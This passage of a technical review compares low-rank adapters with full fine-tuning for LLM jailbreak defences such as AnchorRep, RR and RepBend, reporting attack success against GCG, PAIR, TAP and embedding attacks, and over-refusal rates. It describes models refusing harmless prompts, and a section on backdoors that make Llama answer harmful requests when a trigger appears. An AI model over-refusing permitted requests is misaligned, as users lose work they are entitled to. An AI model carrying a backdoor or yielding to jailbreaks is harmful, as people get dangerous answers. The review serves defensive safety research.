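The parameter column is relative to the all-layer version. Wertheizer and colleagues do not list the target modules, but they give the adapter file size as 50 to 100 MB. Rank-32 adapters on all seven projections would have 84 million parameters and take up 168 MB even at 16-bit precision, so the adapters probably covered fewer modules.

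Every restricted version was easier to attack than the original model. Training must have made these models worse. Too little capacity cannot explain the result on its own, because any adapter can leave the model unchanged by keeping $B$ at zero. The over-refusal scores suggest that the restricted versions became more willing to answer in general, including when attacked. The original Llama refused 66% of the harmless prompts, while most of the restricted versions refused less than 14%.

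The number of parameters also does not predict which restricted versions did best. Adapters in layer 16 alone gave lower attack success on all three sets than adapters in nine layers, despite having about a ninth as many parameters.

Wertheizer and colleagues argue that restricted adapters preserve general ability better, but they compare against the original model, which scored 6.42 on MT-Bench. The all-layer version scored 6.55, and only the nine-layer version scored higher, by 0.03. The all-layer version's over-refusal rate is uncertain because it is 38.5% in the paper's text but 58.3% in its table. Either figure is far above those of most restricted versions.

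### A higher rank in eight layers

The restricted versions had adapters in fewer layers and fewer trainable parameters. To separate the two effects, Wertheizer and colleagues put rank-128 adapters in layers 12 to 19 only. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so rank 128 in these 8 layers gave as many trainable parameters as rank 32 in all 32 layers.

With $\gamma$ at its usual value of 2, 0.3% of the transferred attacks succeeded against the concentrated version, and with $\gamma$ at 1 none did. The rate for the standard all-layer version was 1.1%. The concentrated version refused 5.4% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and answered 1.1% with gibberish. It scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, against 6.38 for the original model in the same evaluation. By these measures, it had a better trade-off between robustness and over-refusal than the all-layer version.

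Rank-32 adapters in layers 12 to 20 failed badly, while rank-128 adapters in almost the same layers succeeded. This is the closest thing to a rank comparison for representation-based defences.

### Do early and late layers have to adapt?

Wertheizer and colleagues first attributed the failures to the frozen layers. They argued that the early layers have to change what reaches layer 16, and the late layers have to adjust to its new activations. The rank-128 result contradicts the strong form of this explanation, because layers 0 to 11 and 20 to 31 were frozen in that run. The team concluded that the restricted versions had failed because they had too few parameters.

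The position of the adapters matters as well as their total parameter count, because the CKA, refusal and coherency terms depend only on activations at layer 16. Adapters above that layer cannot affect these terms and learn only from the KL term, which trains them to keep ordinary outputs normal. The table below therefore counts capacity separately for adapters up to layer 16 and those above it, multiplying the rank by the number of layers in each group. This split assumes that the loss is computed from the output of layer 16.

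| Layers with adapters | Rank | Capacity up to layer 16 | Capacity after layer 16 | Low ASR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 32 | 544 | 480 | Yes |
| 12–19 | 128 | 640 | 384 | Yes |
| 0–15 | 32 | 512 | 0 | No |
| 12–20 | 32 | 160 | 128 | No |
| 14–18 | 32 | 96 | 64 | No |
| 16–31 | 32 | 32 | 480 | No |
| 16 | 32 | 32 | 0 | No |

The version with adapters in layers 0 to 15 failed even though it had 94% as much capacity to change the activations at layer 16 as the all-layer version, and it produced by far the most gibberish. A weaker form of the original explanation could therefore be right, in which something at or after layer 16 has to adapt but layers 16 to 19 may be enough. This does not seem to be true of representation-based defences in general, since RR works with every layer above 20 frozen.

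Seven runs are too few to settle which pattern is real. The most useful additional run would put rank-8 adapters in all 32 layers, for a total capacity of 256, slightly less than the 288 of the failed nine-layer version. If this version resisted attacks, spreading adapters widely could make up for a low rank. If it failed, the case for total capacity would be much stronger. The experiment also had no full-parameter run, so it is unclear whether the two successful versions did as well as an unrestricted update would.

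### Other differences between the runs

The way the reviewers counted successes may exaggerate the rank-128 result. AnchorRep models often give what Wertheizer and colleagues call hollow answers, which sound compliant but contain nothing an attacker could use. One described a fictional mind-reading device, the "Cerebro-Reader 3000". An automated judge flags some of these answers as jailbreaks, and human reviewers then overturn the flags.

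The 0.3% figure counts only successes confirmed by this review, but it is unclear whether the figures for the restricted versions were reviewed in the same way. In one audit of the all-layer Llama model, review lowered the attack success rate from 2.85% to 0.43%. If the restricted figures are unreviewed and reviewers would reject the same share of flagged successes, the nine-layer version's rates would fall from 31, 38 and 44% to about 5, 6 and 7%. Those rates would still be higher than 0.3%, but the effect of rank would be much smaller.

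Hollow answers also make usefulness harder to measure. A hollow answer to a harmless prompt is neither a refusal nor gibberish, so a model could give many of them and still score well on both measures.

The multiplier on the adapter's update may have changed along with the rank. The standard version used a scaling constant of 64 at rank 32, which gives a multiplier of 2. Wertheizer and colleagues do not state the constant for the rank-128 run. If it stayed at 64, the multiplier fell to 0.5, and the adapters trained differently for a reason unrelated to how many directions they could represent.

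Tuning is probably the largest problem. The final AnchorRep recipe came from about 300 training runs. On Mistral, changing any one of its loss weights pushed at least one measure of usefulness past the limit Wertheizer and colleagues had set. They tested the restricted versions at rank 32, apparently with settings chosen for the all-layer version, and those settings may suit other layouts poorly.

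Another of their experiments shows how fragile the recipe is. They kept rank-32 adapters in every layer of Llama 3 and moved only the layer where the loss reads activations:

| Loss layer | ASR: self / anchor / other | Over-refusal, change from original |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 / 3 / 3% | −63.1 points |
| 15 | 21 / 22 / 13% | −35.8 points |
| 16 | 1 / 0 / 2% | −27.5 points |
| 17 | 3 / 2 / 5% | −60.6 points |
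| 18 | 14 / 25 / 21% | −61.7 points |
| 20 | 17 / 20 / 19% | −65.7 points |

Moving the loss by one layer produced failures like those of the restricted versions, without reducing the number of trainable parameters. Wertheizer and colleagues take the sweep as evidence that the features behind compliance sit in a narrow band of middle layers. But the defence succeeded at layers 14, 16 and 17 and failed at 15 and 18, which looks more like unstable training, especially as each result comes from a single run.

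The tuned recipe is fairly stable. When the all-layer Llama model was retrained on four different sets of harmful prompts, reviewed attack success never exceeded 4%. The restricted versions were not retrained in this way, so it is unknown how much their results would vary.

### The layer of the loss and the layers that train

Papers on other representation-based defences also report "layer ablations", but these often vary which layers' activations the loss uses, without changing which layers are trained. A loss at layer 20 can train adapters in any layer up to 20, but moving the loss to another layer doesn't show how many of those adapters the defence needs.

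*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepBend, which pushes activations on harmful text as far as possible from their original values and keeps those on safe text close. An extra loss term makes activations on different harmful prompts resemble each other, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The loss on harmful text applies from layer 20 to the last layer, and the loss on safe text applies to every layer. The adapters have rank 16 and cover all linear layers.

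RepBend lowered the average success rate of eight kinds of attack from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B and from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B. On Llama, compliance with XSTest prompts barely changed (85.1% before, 84.1% after). Yousefpour and colleagues tried early, middle and late layers for the loss and found that late ones worked best. They also reported searching over the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and loss weights, but not rank.

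RepBend worked best on late layers, but AnchorRep failed on Llama 3 when its loss was applied at layer 20. The best depth probably depends on the method, since the losses differ and RepBend uses a dozen layers while AnchorRep uses one. Wertheizer and colleagues tried using two or three layers at once on Mistral. None of these versions lowered attack success, whereas a single middle layer with comparable settings lowered it by 22 points.

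In one comparison, Yousefpour and colleagues trained adapters on the MLP alone for the unlearning method RMU and on all linear layers for the other methods. The average attack success rate on Llama was 10.8% with RMU and 8.6% with their retrained version of RR, but the two methods also use different losses, so this was not a controlled test of target modules.

| Defence | Layers where the loss reads activations | Layers with adapters | Rank |
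|---|---|---|---|
| RR in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 10 and 20 | 0–20 | 16 |
| RR-type recipe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | 10 and 20 | All | 16 |
| RepBend | Harmful text: 20 and above; safe text: all | All | 16 |
| AnchorRep, standard | 16 | All | 32 |
| AnchorRep, concentrated | 16 | 12–19 | 128 |

Comparing published results across these defences would not reveal the effect of rank, because results vary widely even for one method. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes training RR for 500 steps instead of the original 150, because preliminary runs on its models needed longer to reroute harmful activations. Yousefpour and colleagues trained RR for 200 steps on their own data. Their model complied with 89.2% of a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 52.4%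 for the RR model that Zou's group released, though the two had nearly the same average attack success (8.6% and 8.0%).

Wertheizer and colleagues also retrained RR, but they list layers 18 to 30 for the loss instead of 10 and 20. Their Llama version resisted every transferred attack but answered 77% of harmless OR-Bench prompts with gibberish. Such a model would score very well in a comparison that reported only attack success and refusals.

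Changing the loss and adding an attack during training can also have a large effect. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) generalised the losses of RR and RepBend and trained against adversarially chosen examples. They report that the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 5%. When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained this defence on Mistral, the model's MMLU score dropped by 32 points and a third of its answers to harmless prompts were gibberish, so the method also seems sensitive to its settings.

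### Attacks optimised on the defended model

The AnchorRep experiments on rank and layers used only transferred attacks, which an attacker prepares without access to the defended model. These attacks are a weak test of whether an adapter's low rank limits the defence, because a fixed set of suffixes may never exploit the directions that the adapter leaves unprotected.

Against the standard version of AnchorRep on Mistral, suffixes optimised on the original Mistral succeeded 2% of the time, while suffixes optimised on the defended model succeeded 40% of the time. The corresponding attack on the undefended model succeeded 76% of the time, so the defence still helped, but much less than the 2% transfer rate suggests.

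These are the results for attacks aimed directly at Llama 3 8B, the model in the rank and layer experiments:

| Attack | Original model | Standard AnchorRep |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 2% |
| Embedding attack | 68% | 40% |
| PAIR | 50% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 0% |
| TAP | 50% | 42% |

TAP, like PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request. Wertheizer and colleagues did not run these attacks on the rank-128 version or on any of the restricted versions. GCG would reveal little on this model, because the original already resists it. The embedding attack would better test whether rank matters, because it still succeeds 40% of the time against the standard version and a higher rank could lower that rate.

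## Evidence from safety fine-tuning without an attacker

Matched comparisons of adapters and full-parameter updates are easier to find in ordinary safety fine-tuning, where researchers train a model on a fixed set of examples and nobody searches for inputs that defeat the result. These studies are good evidence about how much each kind of update reduces a model's general ability, but weaker evidence about robustness, because a model can do well on a fixed test and still fail on inputs that an attacker would find.

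### Refusal training on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their account of forgetting on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and retraining it to refuse tends to lower its reasoning scores, a drop known as the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked whether adapters could prevent this drop.

The experiments used three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each training example paired a harmful request with a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. The data included no harmless requests. Full-parameter training ran for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and adapter training for 10, with a test after every epoch. The adapters had rank 1 and covered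 only the MLP.

Each model responded to the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the safety of the responses. The reasoning tests were competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP).

Rank-1 adapters made all three models about as safe as full training did. Full training lowered the reasoning scores, while the adapters kept them close to the original models' scores. With adapters, the 14B model's programming score and the 8B model's AIME score dropped slightly, and the 7B model's reasoning scores rose. Results on a second set of harmful requests, BeaverTails, followed the same pattern.

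Some of the drop in performance under full training probably came from over-refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully trained models often refused programming questions unless the test software began the answer for them, and they removed that help to make the test fair. A model trained only on refusals can easily learn to refuse too much. R2D2, CAT and RR include a training loss on harmless text to prevent this, so the advantage of adapters may be much smaller in those defences.

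The learning rate may also have favoured the adapters. Both kinds of training used 0.00005, but Thinking Machines found that the best rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If that ratio holds here, a rate that suited the adapters was far too high for full fine-tuning and would have exaggerated the damage.

### How small the adapter could be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapters on the 14B model. For each setting, they compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning reached at any epoch. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Adding adapters to the attention projections gave no clear benefit over adapting the MLP alone. Within the MLP, adapters on the up projections alone often matched adapters on all three projections, and did better on the programming tests. Adapters on the down projections alone did noticeably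 worse.

They also confined rank-1 adapters on the up projections to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapters on the middle layers, 17 to 32, did as well as adapters on all 48 on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on programming, while those on layers 5 to 20 and 25 to 40 gave worse trade-offs. The middle-layer adapters have only about 300,000 trainable parameters, 0.002% of the model. AnchorRep, by contrast, failed when its rank-32 adapters covered only middle layers.

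This is strong evidence that a model can learn to refuse plainly worded harmful requests through a tiny update. It is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out because they think defending against them typically requires measures beyond fine-tuning, such as input filters or separate detectors. StrongREJECT requests are openly harmful, so the model only has to recognise and refuse them, whereas adversarial training has to make refusal work on inputs that an attacker has optimised to look like something else. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a rank-4 edit kept 98% accuracy on clean text while GCG succeeded 94% of the time, which is a reason not to infer robustness to jailbreaks from refusal of plain requests.

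The result about layers is even less likely to carry over, because adapters in the middle layers cannot correct a perturbation that an attacker adds after layer 32.

The evidence on reasoning scores should carry over better to adversarial training, because measuring the loss of ordinary ability does not require an attacker. But it shows which update is preferable only if both models are equally robust, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman matched them only on plain requests.

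### Why full training makes high-rank changes

Full-parameter training changed the 14B model's weights in many directions, with a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. The results with rank-1 adapters show that safety does not require an update of such high rank, at least for plain requests.

Full training has no incentive to use few directions. Each example can push the weights along slightly different directions, and changes that do nothing for safety can remain in the final update. Suppose that one direction with a singular value of 1 produces all the refusals, while 1,000 others with singular values of 0.3 do nothing useful. The stable rank is then

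$$\frac{1^2+1{,}000\times 0.3^2}{1^2}=91$$

although a rank-1 update would be enough. Stable rank measures how widely a change is spread, not how much of it the model needs. A better test would keep only the strongest $r$ directions of the full update, discard the rest, and attack the resulting model at several values of $r$.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the unneeded directions cause the damage to reasoning. As a partial check, they measured how much each update overlapped with the main directions of the original weights. Rank-4 adapters overlapped less than full training in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly. When they removed the overlapping part of the adapters' update, the model became less safe until they scaled up the remainder. The trade-off between safety and reasoning then improved on three of four reasoning tests and worsened slightly on the other. Overlap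 may explain some of the damage, but the evidence is weak.

### Chat models and fixed jailbreaks

Adapters lost their advantage when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, and measured its usefulness on three short language-understanding tests. Their explanation is that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and occupies fewer dimensions, so an adapter with more rank than needed does more damage. If so, this is a problem for adversarial training with adapters, since adversarial training usually starts from ordinary chat models.

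However, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a large advantage for adapters on three bigger chat models. They trained each model to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts and then tested it on other collections of jailbreaks. The adapter runs and one full-parameter run used only this safety data, while another full-parameter run added 12,000 general examples.

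| Model | Training | WildJailbreak success | MMLU | MT-Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4 | 7.65 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 6.80 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5 | 7.64 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 7.43 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3 | 6.06 | 32.6 |
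| | Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 7.10 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5 | 7.31 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8 | 6.55 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.0% | 6.3 | 3.08 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 5.83 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4 | 6.20 | 12.6 |

Full-parameter training on safety data stopped almost every jailbreak, but this may not mean it makes models more robust than adapters can. Two of the fully trained models scored below 10 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25, so they must often have failed to answer at all. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless requests, which would also explain much of their resistance to jailbreaks.

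On Llama, adapters gave almost the same resistance to jailbreaks as full-parameter updates, with hardly any loss of ability. This is the clearest result in favour of adapters, although a full-parameter run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have done just as well. Given the Llama result, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct may have failed because of its small size or training settings rather than because it is a chat model.

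The advantage also depends on the loss. Mou and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe reply over a harmful one. On Qwen, WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 16.0% of the time after full training and 29.4% with adapters. Full training left MMLU and MT-Bench scores almost unchanged and lowered the MATH-500 score by 4.8 points. A developer who cared most about jailbreaks could reasonably prefer full training here.

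Another of their experiments comes closer to adversarial training. They divided the 15 types of jailbreak in the training data into three groups and added one group per round, as a developer might after red-teaming. After three rounds, attack success on Llama was 1.5% with adapters and 8.7% with full training. But the adapters were trained on refusals and the full model with DPO, so the difference could come from the loss. The new attacks also came from an existing collection, and nobody had optimised them against the model as it changed.

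Matched comparisons of adapters and full fine-tuning are lacking for jailbreak defences, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) partly provides one. It introduced a defence trained with full fine-tuning, then repeated the training with rank-128 adapters on all linear layers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy and the average success rate of four attacks both stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the full fine-tuning results. The compliance score was higher with adapters, at 97.2% versus 95.2% on Llama and 94.4% versus 86.1% on Gemma.

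This suggests that high-rank adapters can match full training on a jailbreak defence and perhaps reduce over-refusal. It leaves open whether lower-rank adapters can do the same. A rank-128 adapter can change eight times as many directions in each matrix as the rank-16 adapters common in RR, and the adapters in this experiment held about 5% of the model's parameters. The results are also averaged over four attacks, which could hide a difference on the strongest one.

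### Classifiers that screen prompts

The most carefully controlled comparison involves models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* trained an encoder and a text-generating decoder, each with about 400 million parameters, on 29,095 labelled prompts. The adapters had rank 16, covered every linear layer and had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the full update. The paper repeated most set-ups for a total of 15 runs each, with different random seeds.

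The encoder initially scored 82.6% with adapters and 84.6% with full fine-tuning on ordinary test prompts from the same source as the training data. The experimenters then used the same procedure to find the best learning rate for each method. After retraining at those rates, adapters scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which were equivalent under a margin set in advance. The original gap therefore came from the learning rate, to which adapters were much more sensitive. At five times the original rate, adapters fell to 68.0% on the validation prompts, while full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2%.

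It is less clear that tuning the learning rates would close the gap on adversarial prompts, because the paper reports the tuned comparison only for ordinary ones. At the original rates, the adapted encoder scored 5.8 points lower than the fully fine-tuned one on WildJailbreak. This gap is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The decoder scored similarly with both methods, but this is less informative because it did less than 8 points better than guessing unless it also learned to write a reason.

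These classifiers also give little support to the idea that adapters reduce over-refusal. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% with adapters and 27.1% with full fine-tuning. Adapters did better only when the decoder learned to write a reason after its verdict, wrongly flagging 29.1% against 34.2% with full fine-tuning. These rates typically varied by 9 to 20 points between runs.

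An experiment with capital letters shows why equal accuracy on ordinary prompts does not guarantee equal robustness. Converting every test prompt to capitals, about the simplest change an attacker could make, lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points. It also changed which method did better:

| Model, at the original learning rates | Lead of full fine-tuning, ordinary text | Lead of full fine-tuning, capitals |
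|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Decoder with a classification layer | 2.8 points | −2.9 points |
| Decoder writing a verdict | 2.7 points | 0.0 points |

The two methods had therefore learned classifiers that failed on different inputs, and neither was consistently more robust. An attacker who could adapt to each classifier would search for the inputs on which it fails. Tests on fixed prompts cannot show which method would leave more of these inputs.

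### Attacks on the training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks on BERT-large, an older language model, using six classification tasks. In untargeted poisoning, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples to lower the model's accuracy. In a backdoor attack, they added a short string of symbols to some examples and gave them all the same label, so that the model would learn to output that label whenever the string appeared.

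With rank-8 adapters, the model lost more accuracy to flipped labels than with full fine-tuning, but it resisted backdoors better. Liang and colleagues then varied the rank from 4 to 512. Accuracy after clean training barely changed, but accuracy after training on flipped labels fell considerably at low ranks (below 16 on a film-review task). Backdoor attacks became more effective as the rank rose.

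Some of the apparent effect of rank may come from a difference in learning rate. Liang and colleagues used 0.00003 for low-rank adapters and a tenth of that for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning.

Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a network's output on another. Take a single layer with inputs $h$ and $h'$ from two examples. In a very wide network, the layer's contribution to the kernel depends on

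$$h^{\top}h'\ \text{ for a full update},\qquad h^{\top}A^{\top}A\,h'\ \text{ for an adapter}$$

where $A$ is the adapter's input matrix at the start of training. $A^{\top}A$ has at most $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the adapter ignores all the other directions in the input. A backdoor works best if the model can learn the trigger without disturbing what it learns from clean examples, and an adapter has fewer directions in which to keep the two apart.

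Liang's group also tested backdoors that make Llama 3.2 3B answer harmful requests when a trigger appears. Three kinds of backdoor succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% of the time with adapters. These percentages fit a test set of 99 prompts, so the differences are only six, four and two prompts and could easily be chance.

Resistance to backdoors should not count as resistance to jailbreaks, because the attacker in these experiments corrupts the data before training and never searches for weaknesses in the finished model. Low rank seems to block backdoors by making it harder for the model to learn that a small feature of the input should reverse its behaviour. This might also hinder a defender, because adversarial training sometimes needs the model to learn such a rule, for example to refuse a disguised harmful request while answering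 a harmless one with nearly the same wording.

### General comparisons of adapters and full fine-tuning

Research on other tasks helps explain when adapters fall behind. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. At commonly used ranks, adapters learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's earlier abilities. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, adapters of ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining (training on a large amount of new text) and instruction tuning, while rank 256 matched it only in instruction tuning.

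These results suggest that adapters may preserve more abilities in safety training because they learn less. A full update that stops early will usually forget less too. Better retention is an advantage of adapters only if the model is also as robust as the fully trained one. Mou's results on Llama come close to meeting that condition on fixed jailbreaks, but the DPO results on Qwen do not.

Thinking Machines later found better results for adapters after tuning the learning rate for each setting. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first but then learned more slowly, and this slowdown began sooner at lower ranks.

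According to the article, adapters match full fine-tuning if they cover all layers, especially the MLP layers, and have enough parameters to store the information learned from the data. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a problem provides roughly one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million parameters, which explains why rank 1 was enough.

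Refusal training seems to meet the second condition easily. At 100 tokens per refusal and one bit per token, Mou's 4,000 refusals would contain 400,000 bits, which rank-1 adapters could also store. Adversarial training is harder to judge because the attacks change as the model does, so the amount to learn keeps growing. Low-rank adapters could therefore match full training early but fall behind in a longer run.

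Large batches could also make adapters do worse than full fine-tuning in a way that looks like a rank limit. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. R2D2's code uses batches of 256 examples, while RR uses 16. If adapters did badly in a rerun of R2D2, a higher rank might not fix the problem.

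Counting parameters also doesn't show which input directions an adapter covers. An adapter with enough parameters to match full fine-tuning on the average scores Thinking Machines measured can still miss a direction that an adaptive attacker would find.

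## What a fair comparison must hold constant

An experiment that trained the same jailbreak defence with adapters and with a full update could still give misleading results about rank, because changing the rank tends to change the size of the update and the best learning rate. Published adapter runs often compress the frozen weights as well. Robustness scores also vary so much between repeated runs that a small experiment could miss a real effect of rank or find one that doesn't exist.

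### Rank and the scaling factor

The simplest experiment compares rank 16 with rank 64 and keeps every other setting the same. An adapter changes a weight matrix by $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, so with $\alpha$ fixed at 16, the multiplier $\frac{\alpha}{r}$ falls from 1 to 0.25, and the experiment varies the strength of the update along with its rank.

How much the update shrinks depends on how training uses the extra rank. Suppose the $r$ rank-1 terms that sum to $BA$ are all the same size. If they all point in the same direction, 64 terms with a multiplier of 0.25 add up to the same total as 16 terms with a multiplier of 1. If they are all perpendicular, each direction gets a quarter of the strength it would have at rank 16, and the Frobenius norm of the whole update halves. Training can compensate by making the entries of $A$ and $B$ larger, but that takes more steps or a higher learning rate.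 A fixed $\alpha$ therefore limits high ranks most when a defence needs many separate directions, which is also when a high rank should help most.

Thinking Machines observed something like the first case early in training. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank. At the first step, every rank-1 term has the same expected update, so dividing their sum by $r$ gives their average. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 later diverged.

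In *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Kalajdzievski (2023) trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Every rank reached a similar loss with the usual multiplier $\alpha/r$, but higher ranks did better with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. He suggests that the usual multiplier may have led Hu and colleagues to conclude wrongly that very low ranks are enough. A jailbreak study could make the same mistake. His main runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, a quarter of CAT's, so a higher learning rate might have helped the high ranks even with the usual multiplier. But he tried other learning rates at rank 4, and none matched the high-rank results.

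Tuning the learning rate may not make up for a poor choice of $\alpha$. One training step changes the product by

$$\Delta(BA)=B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A+\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

Under Adam, the first two terms grow in proportion to the learning rate, but the third grows with its square and isn't guaranteed to lower the loss. Raising $\alpha$ instead scales all three equally. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that a larger $\alpha$ reached lower losses than any learning rate could at a small $\alpha$. At learning rates typical of full fine-tuning, its best $\alpha$ grew roughly with $\sqrt{r}$ and was at least 256 in all four set-ups. Thinking Machines could not improve on an $\alpha$ of 32, although both studies trained Llama 3 models on some of the same data. Because the two studies disagree, a rank experiment should try several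 values of $\alpha$.

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $r$ keeps the multiplier at 1, but the best learning rate then depends on the rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derived this dependence in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*. If the multiplier is constant and $B$ starts at zero, the best rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, so quadrupling the rank halves the best rate. If the multiplier is proportional to $1/r$, the best rate is about the same at every rank, but in their Llama runs slightly higher rates made training diverge.

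Published defences share no convention for setting the rank and multiplier. The version of RR in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* has rank 16 and a multiplier of 1. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* uses rank 64 and a multiplier of 0.5 for CAT. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025), a defence for models that accept images, uses rank 128, a multiplier of 2 and a tenth of that CAT study's learning rate. The multiplier does not confound the rank sweep by He and colleagues because their single-layer edit has none.

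### Update size at a fixed rank

The size of an update affects robustness even when its rank stays the same. *MIXAT* took two Zephyr 7B defences, one trained with MIXAT and one with CAT, and multiplied their finished adapters by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.5. As $\lambda$ rose, attack success fell faster for the MIXAT model, which was robust and lost little usefulness when $\lambda$ was between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, both models refused too much.

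Changing $\lambda$ has the same effect on a finished model as changing $\alpha/r$, so experimenters can use it to test whether update size explains a difference in robustness. If a rank-64 model is less robust than a rank-16 model, they can increase $\lambda$ for the rank-64 adapter and attack the model again. If the gap closes without extra refusals, the rank-64 update was merely too small. They can test a full update the same way by subtracting the original weights from the new ones, multiplying the difference by $\lambda$ and adding the result to the original weights.

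### Learning rate and training length

Adapters need a higher learning rate than full updates. Thinking Machines found a tenfold ratio, which seems to rise to about 15 in runs of under about 100 steps because changes to $A$ have little effect until $B$ has grown. RR's original run was not much longer, at 150 steps.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily an untuned learning rate can create a false result. It compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the largest components of the original weights. On mathematics problems with Gemma 3 1B, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1% when both used a learning rate of 0.00002, but 20.7% and 20.5% when each used its best rate. Across the paper's experiments, tuned methods came within 1 to 2 percentage points of each other. Yet 46 of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants reported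 results at a fixed learning rate. The effect can be much larger than in this example. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), changing only the learning rate raised LoRA's average score from 54.2 to 90.8.

Tuning is harder for a jailbreak defence because the defence must be both robust and useful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes selecting the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out harmful prompts. In a comparison of adapter ranks, that rule would favour settings that refuse too much. A fairer rule would first require a minimum level of compliance with harmless prompts, then choose the most robust setting that meets it.

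Two runs of the same defence can end up at very different points on the trade-off between resisting attacks and complying with safe requests. *MIXAT* reports results for two LAT versions of Llama 3 8B, one released by LAT's developers and one retrained with their code. For the released model, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, and the model complied with 63.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. For the retrained model, the figures were 67.5% and 84.4%. If one had used adapters and the other a full update, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of rank.

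Full-parameter training can also suffer from poor settings. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with R2D2, they used a quarter of the usual learning rate and half the usual batch size to stop accuracy on clean text from collapsing. They kept the number of steps per round the same, so the model saw half as many examples. GCG succeeded against this model much more often than against the Qwen and Pythia versions, and too little training may explain some of the difference.

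The right number of training steps may also depend on rank. RR runs have ranged from 150 to 500 steps. For CAT, *MIXAT* lists 760 steps, while *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* uses 60. A low-rank adapter might match the robustness of a full update at step 60 but not at step 760, so an experiment should measure robustness at several points during training.

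### Four-bit frozen weights

Many adapter runs, including those by Xhonneux and colleagues, compress the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Ordinary full-parameter training cannot use 4-bit weights, because each weight has only 16 possible values and most training steps are too small to move it from one to the next. Adapter training still works because it updates only $A$ and $B$, which stay at higher precision.

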